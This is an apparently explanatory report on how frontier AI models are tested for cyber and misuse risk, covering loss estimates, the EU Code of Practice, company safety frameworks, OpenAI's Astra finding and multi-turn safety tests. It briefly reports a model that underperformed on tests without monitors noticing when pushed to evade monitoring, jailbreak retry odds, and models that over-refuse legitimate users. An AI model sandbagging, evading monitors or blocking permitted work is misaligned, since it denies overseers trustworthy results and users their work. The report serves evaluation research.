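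The estimated effect of AI has not been checked in a comparable way. One expert checked the simulated experts' values for implausible ones, and the researchers compared simulated and human answers in a single scenario. If those answers agreed, that would show that the model imitates experts well, but the experts themselves might be wrong. Murray and colleagues say their results are not forecasts and advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

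Some of the links between scores and risk factors are also weak. The researchers found no suitable benchmark for ransom negotiations, so they used Cybench because its cryptography exercises give some indication of the quality of the attacker's encryption. They had no benchmark for deceiving people either. They assumed that attackers get full use of the AI despite any safeguards and that defenders do not improve in response. Both assumptions raise the estimated risk, while leaving out entirely new kinds of attack lowers it.

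One estimate, for espionage by the most capable states, can be compared with a real case. The simulated experts predicted that the AI of October 2025 would reduce the expected harm, because it would hinder the operators and sometimes mislead them. They lowered each factor only slightly, but the factors are multiplied together, so the total reduction was large. Anthropic had already detected the espionage campaign by then and described it publicly the following month. A net disadvantage is hard to reconcile with a state-sponsored group that used AI for most of its work against about 30 targets. The case doesn't refute the estimate, though, since nobody has published the resulting damage, the group may not belong in the top category, and the model's false claims are an example of the predicted trouble. Part of the predicted reduction was also a statistical artifact. The simulated experts gave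 narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off its high values and lowered the average.

The phishing estimate conflicts with earlier evidence too. The simulated experts predicted the largest increase for amateur phishing, partly because models write good personalised emails, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda had argued from the attack counts that writing emails was probably not the main obstacle. The simulated experts also credited AI with researching victims, which might matter more than writing the emails. To settle this, researchers would need to record how much time phishing groups spend on each part of the work and how many victims respond, as well as the number of attacks.

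The ransomware estimate would be hard to test against future losses. According to survey figures that Murray and colleagues collected, average ransom payments rose 2.6-fold in one year and, by another measure, halved in a later one. Swings of that size could easily hide a 2.5-fold rise in losses due to AI. The probabilities for single steps are easier to check. Researchers could measure how often people of a given skill move from one machine to another in a simulated network, with and without a model, and compare the results with the 65% and 70% in the table.

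Until someone does this, the calculation is more useful for showing where people disagree than for predicting losses. Someone who accepts every other value in the table but expects the number of criminal groups to rise from 10 to 20, instead of to 12, should expect losses of about $430 million a year instead of $258 million. A better score on Cybench or BountyBench would not settle that disagreement, because those benchmarks don't measure how many people will decide to become criminals.

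## What rules and company policies require, and what test reports show

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can check estimates of this kind. European law and developers' own published policies affect how they test a model before release, and their test reports show part of that testing.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's commitments for companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models include matching the test to the attacker. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting, in order to measure accurately the full range "that can likely be attained". Evaluators therefore don't have to find the highest score that any method could ever produce, a task Barnett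 and Thiergart think is impossible.

The Code also requires external validity, meaning that results are calibrated well enough to indicate how the model behaves outside the test. Developers may show this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from real conditions. This documentation is useful to outside readers, but a developer could list every difference between a practice network and a real company's network without knowing how much any of them changes the score.

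Under Appendix 3.2, signatories commit to using at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise both under-elicitation and sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario they are assessing. In the earlier notation, this is the condition s(r, eₐ) ≤ s(r, e∗), which evaluators need to rule out a harm.

Signatories must also test the model as it is expected to be used, for example with equivalent tools and scaffolds. Expected use includes products the developer plans, and products already built on similar models if the developer knows of them and can't rule out similar use of its own model. A company that sells only a chatbot therefore can't ignore that people run comparable models inside coding tools.

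These duties set a minimum level of effort but no maximum. A developer that meets them is well protected against underestimating an attacker but may still overestimate what a novice could do. Appendix 3.2 does not require a separate result for weaker attackers.

### What the Commission can enforce

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

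Companies that don't sign the Code still have to comply with the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must demonstrate this by other means. Their legal duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to request information, demand access to models or recall them started a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that hasn't signed could therefore face enforcement for assessing its risks badly, but it could defend an elicitation method that differs from Appendix 3.2.

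California's law SB-53 instead requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). It remains unclear what counts as a violation, and a developer that promises little in its framework is less likely to violate it.

### The attacker that the developer chooses

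Under the Code, developers choose the misuse actors when they write their risk scenarios. The glossary defines one kind of hostile group as roughly ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, which resembles Zhang's funded group. Appendix 3.2 doesn't refer to this definition, so developers can satisfy the appendix with a weaker attacker if their scenarios contain one.

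Matching such a group would take a lot of work. Ten attackers working for three months, or about 60 business days each, put in 600 person-days. A test team would need 30 people to do as much in 20 business days, the Code's appropriate minimum for most evaluations. But the attackers would spend much of their time on things other than elicitation, and evaluators have advantages. Under the Code, they get access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, to its internal activity where appropriate, and to engineers who fix bugs and refusals that lower the score.

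Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless they searched early and found nobody suitable, or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In the first case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. In the second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, within a small margin, and the developer must know of no new risk scenario or other difference that would materially increase the risk.

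The second exception lets a narrow test decide whether anyone outside the company runs a broader one. The reference model can be one that was already on the market when the Code appeared, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, provided the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This avoids unnecessary work on weak models. But the Frontier Model Forum's warning about comparing question-set scores applies here, because a small difference in score matters more as models approach a dangerous level, though the Code does call for a wide safety margin to cover measurement error.

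### What company frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could improve a lot by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

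In the audit's risk analysis and evaluation area, a company should state how much risk it accepts and connect that limit to measurable signs of danger, including test results. A company that copied the best commitments would score only 39% in this area, the lowest such score of the four areas. The median score was 17%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

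OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI not to deploy a model with High capability until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical capability, the same condition applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A capability test can show which level a model has reached, but someone still has to judge what counts as sufficient. An internal group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations on this.

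Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. This weakens any claim that a model is safe because it failed capability tests, since ruling out a harm requires testing every workable route. Independent internal checks were also rare. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion and Microsoft 25%.

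These percentages measure written promises. A company may test more carefully than its framework requires, or break a promise that earned it a high score. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and their scoring involved subjective judgement.

Companies can also revise their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened theirs without a clear justification, and they argue that outsiders can't tell weakening from sensible adaptation without a log of changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on changes to the company's policy, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such a log helps readers compare models, because two models that both fall below "the threshold" may have been judged against different thresholds.

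### What developers report about elicitation

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the example methods in Appendix 3.2. It found relevant information for three developers, and the table summarises what they reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Weapons tests" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

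| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing or attempts | Flexible token limits in security tests; five attempts at long virology questions | Twelve attempts at security exercises and simulated networks | 10 to 50 attempts in security tests |
| Scaffolds | Security tests | Used where relevant, tests not specified | Security, machine learning and deception tests |
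| Tools | Security and weapons tests | Security tests | Security tests |
| Improved prompts | Weapons tests, after studying failures | Used where relevant, tests not specified | Security and weapons tests |
| Helpful-only model | Weapons tests | Used where relevant, tests not specified | None listed |

The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These developers may have used some without reporting them, but outsiders then cannot interpret a low score. This matters most for models with published weights, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

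Even the three fuller reports are hard to compare. If a model has a 1% chance of solving an exercise on each independent attempt, it would solve the exercise at least once in about 5% of tests with five attempts, 11% with twelve, and 39% with fifty. A reader who saw only the final scores might conclude that one company's model was eight times as capable as another's.

The comparison lists techniques but not the attackers they represent, so a report could mention every technique in the table without showing whether the testers matched a novice or a funded group. To judge that, readers would need to know how many people did the elicitation, how long they worked, and whether their last few improvements still raised the score.

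### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in computer security if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits of all severity levels for them, without human intervention. The second is that it can devise new kinds of attack and carry them out from start to finish against well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

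On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. The announcement cites preliminary internal evaluations and expert assessments but names no test or score. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It needed much less evidence to do this than to find that Astra had reached the level, because it only had to conclude that its tests no longer showed Astra was below it.

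The positive finding came 25 days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen test material in training (contamination), so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens.

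Neither benchmark alone could establish the Critical level, because both start from known flaws. The expert-led tests came much closer to the framework's wording. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built an attack that ran when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a well-protected operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

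These results are strong evidence that Astra has a serious capability, since each attack worked against software built to resist it. Extending them to "many" critical systems still requires an inference. The announcement doesn't name the browser or the operating system, or report how many attempts, how much computing or how much guidance from the experts the attacks took. Without these details, outsiders can't estimate how often Astra would succeed against another target or what an attack would cost.

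The tests also assume better access than an ordinary user has. OpenAI points out that the published results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, a programme for defensive security work, rather than the version most people receive. But a model that needs no one to guide each step leaves less room for elicitation mismatch. If an amateur got the same access, perhaps by stealing an account, a lack of security knowledge would hold them back less than it did with earlier models.

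### When a model no longer fails the test

If Astra had failed these tests, OpenAI could have argued that Astra was safe because it lacked the tested ability. That argument could have followed the template by Goemans and colleagues, which uses exercises as proxies for the attacks in a risk model, with testers trying to draw out the AI's best performance.

The weakest inference is from the exercises to the attacks, because a model that fails the exercises, even after thorough elicitation, might still succeed at attacks the evaluators left out. Astra provides an example involving success rather than failure. In the benchmark of known V8 flaws, it completed part of the task by finding and using two flaws that nobody had reported.

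Once Astra had the ability, OpenAI had to argue that its safeguards would prevent serious harm, much as *Safety cases for frontier AI* had predicted. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can retry. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusal training, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI adds other filters and account monitoring, so this is not an estimate of the risk from the released product.

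OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that accounts for retries. An automated attacker adapts its requests to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. Repeating the test with more attacks shows how quickly the protection weakens. OpenAI also used attackers that were not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to resist familiar ones.

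The system card also reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it. This doesn't undermine the Critical finding, because underperforming can't produce successful attacks. But a low score in another field would be weaker evidence that Astra lacks a dangerous ability there, unless OpenAI also checked for hidden ability.

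### What precaution costs legitimate users

In August the burden of precaution fell mainly on OpenAI, which delayed its work on a model that the public couldn't yet use. After release, more of the burden falls on users. OpenAI first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface stop.

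Because attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can interrupt far more honest users than attackers. Suppose a model receives a million tasks, 100 of which are attacks, and a filter stops 95% of the attacks and 0.5% of the other tasks. It stops 95 attacks and about 5,000 legitimate tasks. If each wrongly stopped task costs the user $20, the total is about $100,000, so the filter is worth having if it saves more than about $1,050 per attack stopped.

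That would be easy to achieve for ransomware. Murray and colleagues' baseline implies an expected loss of about $52,000 per attack. But the filter prevents less loss if the attacker switches to another model, and its mistakes do more harm when they delay someone repairing a dangerous flaw. These mistakes are likely to hurt defenders most, because their requests look most like an attacker's.

The temporary restrictions on Astra's advanced functions seem justified because OpenAI can relax them as it learns more, but could not undo the damage if criminals used the model to attack widely used software. Broad filters on ordinary work are harder to assess. OpenAI expects more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, but its announcement gives no estimate of how often the filters block legitimate tasks. That rate matters as much to the decision as the share of attacks the filters catch.

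### Tests of how a model behaves

Some tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety evaluation" for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and distinguishes these from tests of specific capabilities. Its criticism of single-prompt tests is therefore mainly about measuring whether a model behaves well, and doesn't show that question sets are useless for measuring knowledge.

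Anthropic is concerned that people often obtain harmful information gradually. In one example reported by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a partner with secure finances. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation shows that the user is looking for vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends that testers have another AI model play the user, replying to each answer, and fail the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

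Simulated multi-turn conversations resemble real misuse more closely than a list of blunt requests, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda had already found misleading. But the score then depends on how long the conversations are. A model with an independent 2% chance of a bad answer at each turn would fail about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones. Results are comparable only if the conversations are about equally long and the simulated users equally skilled.

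Refusal rates can mislead in the other direction too. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail people who need support. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance. Anthropic also treats this as a question of construct validity, meaning whether a metric captures what evaluators want to measure. Both measurements would help OpenAI's customers judge the filters on Astra.

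Realistic tests can be dangerous. Ryan quotes Anthropic as saying that it temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, in response to its own incidents. This was a sensible precaution, but real users and attackers have internet access, and under the Code, developers should test a model with the tools it will have in use. Results from tests without internet access may need a larger safety margin, especially in fields such as biology, where a browser can raise scores substantially.

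### Evidence that only some people can see

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private. A full description of Astra's attacks could help criminals exploit the flaws before the software's makers fix them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for withholding some safety information and adds that some of it is commercially sensitive. But outsiders may need some of the withheld details to judge whether a test matched a real threat.

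Anthropic lets outside evaluators see more than the public does. In October it announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

METR's team could answer questions that readers can't answer from published scores, such as how long the red team worked, which failures it examined, and whether the developer had tuned the model to the test. The value of such testing depends heavily on how freely evaluators can choose their own tests and report unwelcome results. The EU Code usefully bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an independent test without the evaluators' express permission. If a developer could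 keep the test questions, it could train the next model on them, and a better score would no longer be evidence that the model had become safer.
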